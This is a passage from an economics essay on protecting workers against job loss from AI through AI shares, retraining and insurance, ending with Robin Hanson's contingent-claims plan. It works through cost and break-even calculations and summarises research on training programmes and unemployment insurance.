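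A few weeks are weak evidence about the long run, but AI shares can fall without making jobs any safer. If investors decide that AI companies have paid too much for their data centres, for example, the shares lose value, yet an employer can still replace clerks with software it already has. Similarly, if many companies sell equally good AI, competition could lower its price, and the gains would go to the businesses that use it and their customers rather than to AI companies. Workers could then lose their jobs to AI without AI shares ever tripling.

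AI shares might hedge a clerk's risk of losing work to AI, but buying more of them would add to the risk that people in the AI industry already carry. Fortune (2026) describes young employees of AI companies whose salary, bonus, career and shares all depend on investors' confidence in AI.

### Why the hedge is expensive and incomplete

If many investors want AI shares as protection, share prices should already reflect that demand. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models this effect. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and supplied an outline and automated tests. According to the paper, AI generated the rest, and Chen then corrected some errors by hand. Chen also says that one result, on when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as written, but the results on share prices don't depend on it.

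The model has two groups, ordinary households and "AI owners", who hold private stakes in AI. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity that displaces workers. In the main version, a singularity raises total consumption by half but halves the households' share of it, so they consume 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what they did before, a loss of 25 percent.

AI shares pay off at the singularity, when the portion of all dividends they provide rises from 15 to 32 percent. Total dividends also rise by half, so dividends from AI shares grow to 3.2 times their earlier level, while those from other shares grow by only 20 percent.

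The extra money also arrives when households are poorer, and economists usually assume that a dollar is worth more to someone who has less. The model uses a common formula for this, with a risk aversion of 4. After the 25 percent loss, an additional dollar is worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much as before. Investors will therefore pay a high price for shares that provide money after such a loss.

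The price-dividend ratio, which is how many dollars investors pay for each dollar of yearly dividends, follows from these assumptions:

P/D = A ÷ (1 − A), where A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × 0.75^(−γ) × Γ]

Here β (0.96) reflects impatience, g (2 percent) is normal growth, γ (4) is risk aversion, p is the yearly chance of a singularity, ξ is the chance that the singularity kills everyone, and Γ is the growth in dividends when it happens. Suppose p is 1 percent and ξ is zero. For other shares Γ is 1.2, so A is 0.905 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2), or 0.930, and investors pay 13.3 times dividends. For AI shares the calculation is longer, because each further singularity raises their dividends by less, and the result is 26.5. A 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity therefore makes AI shares twice as expensive as others relative to their dividends. At 0.1 percent the multiples barely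 differ (10.4 for AI shares and 9.8 for others). A risk of extinction also narrows the gap, because investors would not be alive to use the dividends.

For a worker, the high price of AI shares works like an insurance premium. The model's figures imply that in a year without a singularity, AI shares return about 5.8 percent and other shares 9.7 percent. On a stake of $52,500, the difference is roughly $2,000 a year in lost returns. Maggiulli also argues that AI shares already reflect investors' hopes for AGI and could lose a lot of value if it doesn't arrive.

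Listed AI shares are an incomplete hedge because households can't buy everything that would gain from a singularity. Founders hold large stakes that aren't for sale, some companies haven't listed their shares, and others don't exist yet. Households therefore bid for the listed shares instead. One worker can improve their protection this way, but when everyone tries, much of the effect is to raise the price. Most of this premium would disappear if households could also own part of the rest, because they would then share in the gains from the AI that displaced them.

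The model is more useful for explaining prices than for planning a household's investments, because it treats all households as one investor and assumes their loss in a singularity instead of deriving it from what they own. It therefore can't show how many AI shares anyone should buy. Actual prices don't confirm the model either. The technology-heavy Nasdaq has outpaced the S&P 500 since 2015, but growth in earnings explains part of this, as the paper acknowledges.

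### When transfers become worth their cost

Government transfers could provide some of the protection that markets don't. In Chen's model, the government taxes AI owners after a singularity and gives the money to households. Some of the revenue is wasted, and the wasted share grows with the tax rate. In the version with more waste, a 30 percent tax wastes 27 percent of the revenue it raises.

Suppose total consumption before the singularity is 100, of which households have 70. In an extreme singularity, the total rises to 1,000 but the households' share falls to a twentieth of its old level, which leaves them with 35, half of what they had before. The owners have the other 965. A 30 percent tax on the owners raises about 290, and 211 of that reaches households. They then have 246, three and a half times as much as before the singularity.

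The paper concludes that growth on this scale can make even grossly inefficient transfers effective, although their waste makes them unattractive in ordinary circumstances. Its formula suggests that they become useful at much lower levels of growth. In the milder singularity described above, the total rises to 150 and households have 52.5. The same wasteful tax brings them to about 74, slightly more than they started with. If displacement came without any growth, however, households would fall to 35, and no tax rate could bring them above about 53. For transfers to work, AI must create a large gain that the government can tax.

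Owners lose more than households receive, and whether that waste is acceptable is partly a matter of values. But the timing favours a contingency plan, because a tax that starts only after a singularity causes none of this waste if the singularity never happens, whereas an investor who hedges with AI shares pays for protection every year. Chen's paper suggests that such transfers "may be worth designing in advance".

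### The case for preparing privately anyway

A household can start saving today without waiting for government action. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends building up substantial savings in case wages collapse. He also suggests that well-chosen investments and long-term fixed-rate debt could do well in an AI boom. The advice is meant to be useful even if AGI is not close, which is certainly true of saving more but less obviously true of taking on debt.

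The economic argument for owning assets is strongest if the demand for human work falls permanently. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* illustrates it with a standard formula for output, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is technology. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.4, and AI systems that can do any job multiply the supply of labour by ten while capital and technology stay the same. Output quadruples, but each worker, human or artificial, now adds less to it, so the wage falls by 60 percent while the return on each unit of capital quadruples. More capital or better technology would push wages back up, so the result depends on whether they grow fast enough to offset the growth in labour. The article calls the argument plausible but "not airtight".

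This reasoning is why people say capital will matter more after AGI. If it is correct, those who own assets when wages fall will keep their income, while those who rely on wages will have no way to catch up. A worker who accepts this has good reason to save more now, while their work still pays well.

The typical shareholding is too small to replace the pay lost if a worker never finds another job. The worker on $60,000 would lose $1.2 million in pay if they stopped working 20 years before retirement. Covering that loss with AI shares that triple in value would take a stake of $600,000. The median direct shareholding of $30,000 would gain $60,000 if it tripled, which is one year's pay.

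Others doubt that private wealth would matter so much. In the discussion of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, one commenter says extra money is less valuable to people who want ordinary comfort than to those whose ambitions grow with their means, who might want to buy whole galaxies. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* includes the objections that goods may become so abundant that people need less money, and that governments may limit what capital can buy. These outcomes are plausible, but a family with a mortgage can't count on them.

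People who expect very powerful AI can also reasonably manage their money in the usual way. Which fund someone bought in 2026 will hardly matter if AI makes everybody rich, and savings are no use if AI kills everybody. Personal choices matter most if AI turns out to be about as important as the internet, and in that case the usual advice to save steadily and spread investments widely still works. But according to *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, some people who expect very powerful AI suggest not saving for retirement at all, and others suggest saving more than normal.

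The argument leaves out a future in which AI makes a country rich but many of its people get none of the gain. Private wealth would matter a great deal then, but most families couldn't build up enough in time. Todd also advises becoming a citizen of a country likely to control the wealth from AI, such as the United States, to benefit from large-scale redistribution. For someone without a large portfolio, citizenship could be worth more than any of the four financial strategies, but only if the government decides to redistribute.

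## What changing occupation or retraining can protect against

Most workers' savings and shares can replace only a small part of the pay they still expect to earn. Moving to an occupation that AI is less likely to take over protects that pay more directly. The worker pays for the move up front, in tuition and lost wages, and gets the money back only if the new occupation lasts long enough.

### How long a new occupation has to last

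Suppose a worker has lost a $60,000 job and could get another straight away that pays 20 percent less, or $48,000. A year's full-time course would qualify them for an occupation that pays $60,000. Holzer (2026) reports in *Workforce Development in the United States*, a review of the evidence on American job training, that community colleges charge about $100 per credit. A year's course of 30 credits therefore costs about $3,000, and the worker also gives up $48,000 in pay.

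years to break even = (tuition + pay lost while training) ÷ yearly increase in pay

The worker breaks even after a little over four years in the new occupation ($51,000 ÷ $12,000). If the occupation lasts ten years, they end up $69,000 ahead. If AI takes it over after three, they are $15,000 behind and have to find another occupation. The calculation ignores tax, interest and the time it takes to find work after the course. It also assumes that the $48,000 job is safe. If that job could disappear too, the calculation understates the value of retraining.

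| Training | Cost | Years to break even | Result if the occupation lasts 10 years | Result if it lasts 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year full-time, pay rises by $12,000 | $51,000 | 4.3 | +$69,000 | −$15,000 |
| Six months full-time, pay rises by $12,000 | $25,500 | 2.1 | +$94,500 | +$10,500 |
| Six months full-time, pay rises by 7 percent | $25,500 | 7.6 | +$8,100 | −$15,400 |
| One year of evening classes, pay rises by $12,000 | $3,000 | 0.3 | +$117,000 | +$33,000 |

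Short courses and evening classes usually raise pay less than longer courses do. They would otherwise be the best protection, because lost pay makes up almost all the cost of full-time training. In a Kentucky study that Holzer cites, certificates that took less than a year raised earnings by 5 percent for men and 7 percent for women, compared with 21 and 45 percent for longer diplomas. Short certificates did better in California, but nobody has established why. Evening students keep their wages, but working full-time is one of the reasons people don't finish their courses.

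People who change occupation often have to start again in a junior job. This is risky if the hiring slowdown that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers reflects a shortage of junior jobs.

### Which workers could move

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated how well workers in 356 occupations could cope with losing their jobs. These occupations cover 95.9 percent of the American workforce. The index combines four measures:

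- the typical worker's savings, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debts
- how well the occupation's skills suit other occupations
- how densely jobs of all kinds are packed into the areas where its workers live
- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

The second measure is a weighted average:

Tᵢ = Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)sᵢⱼ ÷ Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)

Here Eⱼ is the number of jobs in another occupation, gⱼ is its officially projected growth from 2024 to 2034, and sᵢⱼ is how similar its skills are to those of the worker's current occupation, with 1 meaning identical. Suppose a clerk has only two alternatives. One has 3 million jobs, is projected to shrink by 10 percent and has a similarity of 0.9. The other has 1 million jobs, is projected to grow by 20 percent and has a similarity of 0.5. The clerk's score is (2.7 × 0.9 + 1.2 × 0.5) ÷ 3.9, or about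 0.78.

Manning and Aguirre put the four measures on a common scale, averaged them with equal weight and ranked the occupations by adaptability from 0 to 100. Marketing managers score 100, general office clerks 22, and most secretaries and administrative assistants 14. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for adaptability. Most of them do clerical and administrative work, and their share of local jobs is highest in college towns and state capitals.

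The result is reassuring about most exposed workers, but mainly because they have savings. Exposure correlates at 0.59 with savings and only 0.23 with transferable skills. Savings pay for a longer job search, but Manning and Aguirre found little evidence that they lead to a better-paid job.

The index also counts a similar occupation as an option even if AI threatens it equally. For example, web designers have a top score, but two obvious alternatives, web developers and software testers, are also in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. A worker who wants a hedge needs an occupation close enough to their own to enter but different enough that the same software won't take it over.

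Age matters too. Manning and Aguirre cite a finding that displaced workers aged 55 to 64 are 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. Older workers also have less time to recover the cost of retraining. Someone who starts the one-year course at 60 and retires at 65 would work for four years afterwards, slightly too few to break even.

### What training has achieved

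Gains from training are usually much smaller than the $12,000 a year in the example. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* summarises a review by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff of Anthropic, which covers 56 randomised American studies. Each offer of a training place raised earnings by about $1,000 a year and cost about $13,000, so the extra earnings take about 13 years to match the cost. However, the government recovers more than half of its spending through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments.

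Displaced workers, who are often older and have lost well-paid jobs, often gain less from training than other trainees. Holzer describes two careful studies of federally funded training in which disadvantaged adults gained 11 to 16 percent in earnings but displaced workers gained less or nothing. Displaced workers who enrol at community colleges do somewhat better, earning roughly 7 to 10 percent more than if they hadn't enrolled. If the one-year course raised pay by only that much, the worker in the example would need 11 to 15 years to break even.

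Only about 5 percent of participants in the main federal system received training between 2017 and 2023, according to *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026), which analysed 23 million periods of participation. The rest got lighter help, such as job-search assistance. Among people with recorded jobs both before and after, 45 percent returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. The study leaves out people who didn't find work, so actual outcomes are probably worse. It measures automation risk by how routine a job is, which is a poor guide to a job's exposure to AI.

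The most encouraging evidence about displaced workers comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that offers training and longer unemployment benefits to people who lose their jobs because of imports or offshoring. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) used records of about 300,000 people to compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. This was possible because applications were assigned almost at random to officials, some of whom were more lenient than others.

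Workers who took up the programme gave up about $10,000 of income while training. After ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher wages. But their yearly advantage shrank, and it was gone by the tenth year. Hyman thinks the skills became obsolete. Part of the evidence is that the gains faded only in states where training was short. The worker whose new occupation lasts three years also loses the benefit of retraining, but sooner.

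The programme also spent about $10,000 a year on training, for two years, and $15,000 a year on benefits. Counting all of this as cost, Hyman estimates a return of between 0 and 9.1 percent a year. He considers that a lower bound because some eligible workers never took up the help. Someone who paid the $20,000 for training themselves would have kept about $30,000 of the gain, but would have needed another way to cover living expenses for two years.

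Programmes that train people for one industry with strong demand, in close contact with its employers, have done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reports lasting earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent in randomised evaluations. The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs, not from more people working. Participants in Project Quest, which prepares people for health care jobs in San Antonio, were still earning 15 percent more than the comparison group in the eleventh year. According to Katz and colleagues, Per Scholas, which trains people for IT jobs in New York, cost about $4,500 more per person than the services the comparison group used and raised earnings by about $28,700 over five years.

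It is hard to know how far these results apply to an office worker displaced by AI. Most participants had low incomes and no degree, so they had more to gain from a first good job than someone who had already earned $60,000. The programmes also screen applicants with reading and mathematics tests, and some require a drug test. Researchers randomly assigned places only among applicants who passed, so the comparison is fair but does not measure how the programmes would affect those who failed.

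Expanding the best programmes has been difficult. One of the four organisations that used the same model as Per Scholas produced almost no gain in earnings. An attempt in the 1990s to copy a successful Californian scheme, the Center for Employment Training, was also disappointing. Holzer considers it very uncertain whether the best programmes can grow. Apprenticeships look promising, with estimated gains of roughly 30 to 40 percent, but nobody has tested them in a randomised trial, and employers may choose apprentices who would have done well anyway.

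### Why good advice fails when many people follow it

Suppose a town has 1,000 electricians who earn $60,000 each, and its residents spend a fixed $60 million a year on their work. Displaced clerks could earn $48,000 without retraining. If one clerk retrains as an electrician, electricians' pay falls by about $60, and the clerk earns almost $12,000 a year more than without the course. If 250 clerks retrain, 1,250 electricians share the $60 million and earn $48,000 each. The clerks never recover the cost of the course, and the original electricians lose $12,000 a year, though AI can't do any of their work.

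Pay falls less if cheaper electricians attract more customers. If a 1 percent fall in pay creates work for 2 percent more electricians, the 250 newcomers bring pay down to about $53,700. They then gain $5,700 a year, so they need nine years to break even instead of about four. Pay would also recover if the town grew. But even in a trade that is safe from AI, pay can fall when people leave jobs threatened by AI and move into it.

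The same can happen in other safe occupations. Manning and Aguirre warn that an influx of former clerks could make child care workers more vulnerable, although AI can do little of the work of child care. Holzer notes more generally that when training happens on a large scale, newly trained workers can push out people who already had the skill and lower the pay for it. People who don't train may gain, because fewer workers compete for their jobs. Studies that compare a few hundred trainees with a few hundred other applicants can miss most of these effects.

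Jobseekers probably crowd each other out most when unemployment is high. Katz and colleagues describe a French experiment in which young people who got help with their job search found work partly at the expense of other jobseekers. This happened where jobs were scarce but not where employers were short of workers. A strategy that works during ordinary turnover could therefore fail in a recession, when more people need it.

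The courses can fill up too. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, represents the number of people who complete their retraining each year as

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where U is the number of people training or waiting, Z is the most the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the rate at which people finish when there is no queue. Say Z is 100,000 and ρ is 1, so retraining normally takes a year. With 10,000 people in the system, it still takes barely more than a year on average. With 300,000, only about 95,000 finish each year and the average is more than three years. For the worker in the example, two more years without pay would add $96,000 to the cost.

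Levy Yeyati then compares two scenarios in which AI eventually displaces the same number of people. In the slower one, AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual use, and 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good. In the faster one, it takes 4.4 years, and 26 percent leave. The 26 percent figure depends on training capacity staying fixed, and fewer workers could leave if a government added training places quickly. Even so, a displaced worker's chances of staying in the labour force depend heavily on how many others lose their jobs at the same time.

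### What workers can do better than governments

Workers know things about themselves that adaptability indexes don't measure. Two payroll clerks can have the same score even though one has worked on building sites every summer and the other has a bad back, or one has a partner whose wage could support them both during a retraining course. Sector programmes screen applicants partly to learn some of this, such as how motivated they are.

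Workers can also act sooner than public programmes. A clerk who sees work declining can apply for a course next term, without waiting for a programme to open or for an official to decide who is eligible. Trade Adjustment Assistance failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). The first people to enter a safe trade also get its full wage, before later entrants push it down.

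Individual choices may also spread people across more occupations than a single official plan would. If pay for electricians falls, a clerk deciding how to retrain has a reason to consider plumbing instead. A ministry that has already paid for 10,000 places on an electricians' course is slower to change direction. Some programmes do adapt, such as Per Scholas, which moved from computer repair to a wider range of IT skills as demand changed and produced large gains both before and after the move.

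Individual decisions could account for much of the adjustment if AI spreads gradually, but a sudden fall in demand for a skill leaves no time for them. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that when demand for a skill declines slowly, some of the people who have it retire and new workers choose other fields, so employers lay off fewer people.

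*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026) recommends only steps that would be worth taking even if nothing transformative happened for fifteen years. This is a sensible rule for anyone choosing now. Evening classes that lead to a better-paid job meet it. Giving up a good salary for a year to enter a trade that pays the same doesn't, because the move is worthwhile only if the old job disappears.

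Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) describes a study by Karen Ni and colleagues. The study found that displaced workers benefited from training even when they entered occupations at risk of automation, although those who aimed for jobs more exposed to AI gained less.

### What public information and funding add

Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that participants in the federal system must choose from more than 75,000 programmes without comparable data on their results. If the government published completion rates and later earnings for each programme, workers could avoid courses that rarely lead to better earnings. *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* (Lee, Soroushian and colleagues, 2025) also calls for more timely and detailed occupational data and for new data that follow individual workers over many years. Enrolment figures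 would be just as useful, because without them a list of the courses with last year's highest-earning graduates could send too many people into the same trade.

Funding helps people who can't afford a course that would pay off. Lee and colleagues want to extend Pell grants, which help low-income students pay for college, to more high-quality short courses. But tuition is 6 percent of the cost in the one-year example, so a worker whose grant covered only tuition would still have to find the other $48,000.

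Lee and colleagues also suggest loans whose repayments depend on how well the borrower does. Suppose a lender covers the full $51,000 and takes half of the worker's $12,000 pay rise for as long as the new occupation lasts, up to ten years. If it lasts ten years, the worker gains $60,000 and the lender makes $9,000. If it lasts three, the worker still gains $18,000 instead of losing $15,000, but the lender loses $33,000.

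If both outcomes were equally likely, the lender would lose $12,000 on average, so a private lender would refuse or ask for a larger share. Lending to many people who train for the same occupation doesn't spread this risk, because if AI took over that occupation, they would all stop repaying at once.

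## Which part of the risk to pool through the state

Anyone who sells protection against displacement by AI faces the same danger as the lender who finances retraining: many customers may need the money at once. One response is to have the government carry the risk instead. The economic argument for this has three premises:

- Private insurers can't profitably cover job loss. The people most likely to lose their jobs are the keenest to buy (adverse selection), and people who have cover do less to avoid or shorten unemployment (moral hazard).
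- Sharing doesn't remove a common shock, because the people who would have to help each other suffer the same loss.
- Only a state can make everyone join, borrow against later years and tax those who gain.

All three are partly true, but they apply to different parts of the risk.

### Why so few companies insure jobs

Hardly anyone has private insurance against losing a job, though millions of people insure their lives and their health. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, describes two American companies that tried to sell it. PayCheck Guardian started in 2008 and stopped in 2009, when industry consultants suggested that buyers knew their own prospects better than the company did. IncomeAssure sold policies that topped up state benefits. Hendren roughly estimates that its premiums were more than six times the expected payout.

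Suppose three workers could each lose $105,000, the cost of displacement in the earlier example of a worker on $60,000. Their chances of losing it are 2, 8 and 20 percent. Each worker knows their own risk, but the insurer doesn't. The average risk is 10 percent, so the insurer charges everyone $10,500. Each worker will pay up to 60 percent more than their own expected loss. For the safest worker that limit is $3,360, so they decline. The other two have an average risk of 14 percent, so the price rises to $14,700. The middle worker will pay at most $13,440 and declines too. That leaves only the worker most likely to claim, and the price rises to $21,000.

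Hendren tested whether workers know this much, using a survey that asked Americans over 50 how likely they were to lose their jobs in the next 12 months. Their answers helped predict who lost their jobs, even after Hendren allowed for industry, occupation, pay, length of service and other facts an insurer could check. Households also acted on what they knew, spending 2.7 percent less on food in the one to two years before unemployment, while they still had their normal income.

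From such behaviour, Hendren estimates that workers would pay up to about 60 percent more than the fair price. To cover the riskier people a policy would attract, an insurer would need a markup of at least 77 percent on average. The best estimate is 336 percent, even for the most favourable group of buyers. A six-month wait before claiming would lower the 77 percent minimum only to 58 percent. Selling only to people with more than five years' service would raise it to 110 percent, because the few who know their jobs are at risk cost a lot compared with colleagues who rarely claim.

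Public benefits don't seem to be the reason private insurers stay out of the market. Hendren estimates that without these benefits workers might accept a markup of about 180 percent, three times what they would accept with them, but still too little to attract insurers. Fear of AI could raise demand if it made people overestimate their risk. Hendren calculates that they would have to overestimate it almost sixfold for private insurance to be viable, although the paper's figures seem to imply only about two and a half times (4.3 ÷ 1.75).

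Companies do sell narrower policies. Insurers in Russia offer job-loss cover. An economist interviewed by the news agency Moskva (2026) recommends it mainly to people with loans, who could use the payout for their monthly instalments.

Hendren's estimates describe ordinary job loss among older workers. Workers may have less inside knowledge about job losses from AI, since staff in an accounts department may not suspect that software will replace them next year. That would weaken adverse selection. But a loss that surprises everyone is also more likely to hit many people at once, which gives insurers a different reason not to offer coverage.

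### How much cover to make compulsory

A government can keep the safe workers in the pool by requiring everyone to join. All three workers in the example then pay $10,500 and have full cover. The safest worker pays $8,400 more than their expected loss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much they value the cover and how much it changes people's behaviour.

Sweden provides unusually good evidence on this because it lets workers choose whether to buy more unemployment insurance. Everyone has a basic benefit, which was worth less than a fifth of the median wage in the 2000s. For a monthly premium, workers could exchange it for one that paid 80 percent of their former earnings, up to a cap. The government charged almost everyone the same premium.

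Landais, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) used records of the whole Swedish workforce in *Risk-based Selection in Unemployment Insurance* and found that workers with more generous cover were about 2.3 times as likely to be unemployed as those with less. Adverse selection explains only 25 to 30 percent of this difference. Moral hazard explains the rest, meaning that the generous benefits themselves increased unemployment considerably. *Identifying Risk-based Selection in Social Insurance* (2022) also finds adverse selection in Denmark's voluntary scheme.

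About 86 percent of Swedish workers bought the better cover before 2007. Landais and colleagues conclude that forcing the others to buy it would have done more harm than good, because they valued it at less than it would have cost. In a model by the economist Maksym Khomenko, a mandate reduces the benefit that consumers get from unemployment insurance by 49 percent on average. Voluntary contracts that people can join only at fixed times, and for a set period, increase it by 58 to 95 percent. These restrictions stop people from signing up just before a layoff.

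Sweden's experience is hard to reconcile with Hendren's conclusion that no price would work. In 2007 the government raised the premium enough to end its subsidy, and demand fell fairly little. Landais and colleagues estimate that 83 percent of workers would buy the cover at a price that reflected the extra cost of insuring the last person to join. But the Swedish government covers the insurance funds' deficits. Voluntary cover may be possible when someone other than the insurer bears the risk of a very bad year.

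The first premise therefore supports compulsory basic cover, but not compulsory generous cover. Basic cover protects people who misjudge their risk and those whom a private insurer would turn away. Hendren points out that moral hazard alone can't rule out a private market, because a small amount of insurance hardly changes anyone's behaviour. Moral hazard matters more as the benefit gets larger.

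### A pool that runs short

A pool can run out of money even when everyone is in it. Suppose each worker has a 10 percent chance of losing $105,000 over the next ten years. The fair premium is $10,500 for the decade, or $1,050 a year. If the losses were unrelated, like the house fires in the earlier example, the premiums would almost always roughly cover them.

Now suppose the same 10 percent is the expected value of a 1-in-6 chance that AI displaces half of all workers and a 5-in-6 chance that it displaces only 2 percent (1/6 × 50 + 5/6 × 2 = 10).

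| | Chance | Workers displaced | Claims per member | Premium | Balance per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few lose their jobs | 5 in 6 | 2% | $2,100 | $10,500 | +$8,400 |
| Many lose their jobs | 1 in 6 | 50% | $52,500 | $10,500 | −$42,000 |

The premium is right on average, but it is far too high in a good decade and far too low in a bad one. The pool could save the surplus from good decades, but it would need five of them to build up $42,000 per member, and the chance of five in a row is only 40 percent. It could instead charge everyone $52,500 at the start and refund most of it if the losses never came, but few households could pay that much upfront.

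Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the danger that a single shock will cause many losses at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring damage caused by AI agents, predicts that this risk will grow as businesses rely more on a few AI companies. The same dependence could also make job losses more correlated.

Hendren gives two reasons to think common shocks don't explain the lack of private insurance. In the survey, which covered about two decades, including a severe recession, the survey year explained only 0.19 percent of the variation in who lost a job. And an insurer that feared a bad year could write policies that pay less when national unemployment is high.

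That small percentage is a poor guide to whether an insurer would survive. If 3 percent of workers lost their jobs in a normal year and 6 percent in one year out of six, differences between years would explain only 0.4 percent of the variation in individual job losses, but claims would double in the bad year. In the AI example, which of the two outcomes occurred would explain 36 percent. A policy that excluded bad years would protect the insurer but hardly help the worker. Of the 10 percent chance of losing a job, more than 8 points come from the outcome in which half of all workers lose theirs, so the policy would pay nothing for five out of every six job losses.

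The second premise is still slightly overstated, because when half of the workers lose their jobs, the other half can help them. To fill the gap, everyone still in work would have to pay another $84,000, or $16,800 a year for five years, which is 28 percent of a $60,000 salary. The pool can spread the loss so that everyone loses $52,500, instead of half losing $105,000 and the rest nothing, but it can't reduce the total.

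*We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (AI Frontiers, 2025) proposes compulsory "AI Displacement Insurance." Employees would contribute through payroll, and freelancers would pay every quarter. The article acknowledges that contributions to social insurance shrink in a recession just as claims surge, and suggests an additional levy on companies that use a lot of AI.

### What borrowing and taxing can add

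A state could borrow the missing $42,000 per worker. Repaying it over 30 years at 2 percent interest after inflation would cost about $1,900 a year per worker, or 3 percent of a $60,000 salary. At 6 percent, it would cost about $3,050 a year, and rates could well rise if AI made the economy boom. If half the workers never found another job, each of the others would have to repay twice as much.

A private insurer couldn't do the same, because its customers would leave instead of paying off its old debts. It could raise money in advance by selling catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but let the insurer keep their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which examines liability for AI failures and not job loss, says nobody has yet found a suitable measure of an AI disaster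 to base such a bond on. It also warns that the bond might not pay out when the insurer has large losses, or might pay out when the insurer has none.

Borrowing helps with a temporary shock. If wages don't recover, the state needs another source of income, and its power to tax matters most. In the bad case, workers lose an average of $52,500 each. If AI does the same work, that money goes to employers, AI companies and customers instead. Leaving aside the cost of running the AI, a tax would have to take 80 percent of this gain to cover the $42,000 gap. If AI also raised total income by another $52,500 per worker, 40 percent of the combined gain would be enough.

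No association of workers can do this, because it has no claim on the people who gain. Taxing the gains gives workers a claim on income that they couldn't have bought. Chen points out that much of the ownership of AI companies isn't for sale.

Gulf Times' *The AI age requires inequality insurance* proposes tax rules that would automatically raise rates on the richest if inequality increased. It acknowledges that full protection in the most extreme cases might require rates high enough to discourage work, so it recommends partial protection in those cases, much as car insurance leaves the driver to pay part of a repair.

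Of the $10,500 fair premium, $2,100 pays for the 2 percent of workers who lose their jobs in either case. An insurance fund can cover that from contributions. The other $8,400 is the cost of the common shock, and the state needs to be able to borrow and tax to cover it.

### Robin Hanson's plan for insurance without an insurer

The economist Robin Hanson has long proposed a private way to insure against the common shock. Someone defines an event, such as the labour force participation rate falling from above 35 percent to below 10 percent within ten years, and sets a date before which it must happen. Someone then puts a broad mix of assets, such as global share, bond and property funds, into a trust and splits each unit into two claims. One becomes the whole unit if the event happens before the date, and the other does if it doesn't. Workers buy the first kind and investors buy the second.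 As the date approaches, workers switch to claims with a later date.

Suppose a unit is worth $100 and investors think the event has a 5 percent chance. The workers' claim might then cost about $5 and the investors' claim about $95. A worker could buy $105,000 of protection for $5,250. If the event never happens, the worker loses the $5,250 and the investor gets a $100 unit for $95.

This avoids most of the problems of ordinary insurance. Because the payout depends on a national statistic, workers' private knowledge about their own jobs is almost irrelevant, and no individual can trigger it by working less hard. The assets are already in the trust, so the pool can't run short.

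Hanson expects plenty of sellers, since most investors seem to consider the event remote and would welcome the extra return. The most natural sellers may be founders and employees of AI companies, who will probably be rich anyway if robots take most jobs. If AI disappoints, the investors' claim would offset some of their losses on their shares.

But workers would probably have to pay more than $5. If a dollar after the event were worth 3.2 times as much as one before it, as in Chen's example of a 25 percent loss, workers might be willing to pay about $14. The price would depend on how many investors were willing to sell for less. Because the price would reflect more than the event's probability, it would only roughly indicate how likely the event is, although Hanson lists such a forecast as one of the plan's benefits.

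Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1 percent yearly risk costs about $300 a year. That covers one year's pay. The worker on $60,000 who never found another job would lose $1.2 million over 20 years. Insuring all of it against the same risk would cost about $12,000 a year, a fifth of their salary. The cost would fall as the worker neared retirement and had less pay left to lose.

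The people who most need such claims could afford very few of them, since many low earners don't have even $100 in savings. Hanson suggests that technology companies could buy claims for their employees, and cities or regions for their residents. Giving $105,000 of cover to each of the about 169 million Americans in the labour force would also require a trust with almost $18 trillion of assets, and investors willing to pay for the other claim on all of it.

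The chosen event is also very extreme. If half of all American workers lost their jobs and none of them found another, participation would fall from about 63 to 31 percent, and these claims would pay nothing. A threshold of 50 percent would cover more of the risk, but the claims would be more expensive, and an ageing population could bring participation closer to the threshold even without job losses from AI.

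Regulation is another obstacle, and Hanson thinks changing it may be most of the work. In the United States, the main barrier is probably the Commodity Exchange Act. It generally lets ordinary people buy contracts tied to economic events only on registered exchanges, and it restricts private deals to institutions and the very rich. Exchanges already list contracts on the unemployment rate, so the law doesn't rule out the idea entirely. But a claim that pays in fund shares could also count as a security and need separate registration.

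Even if the plan were legal, it would still rely on the state, because workers would collect only if courts enforced their claims at a time when most people had no job and a few owned most of the wealth. The plan does have an advantage over national taxes, because global funds would give workers a share of profits made in other countries.

### Reasons to distrust the government

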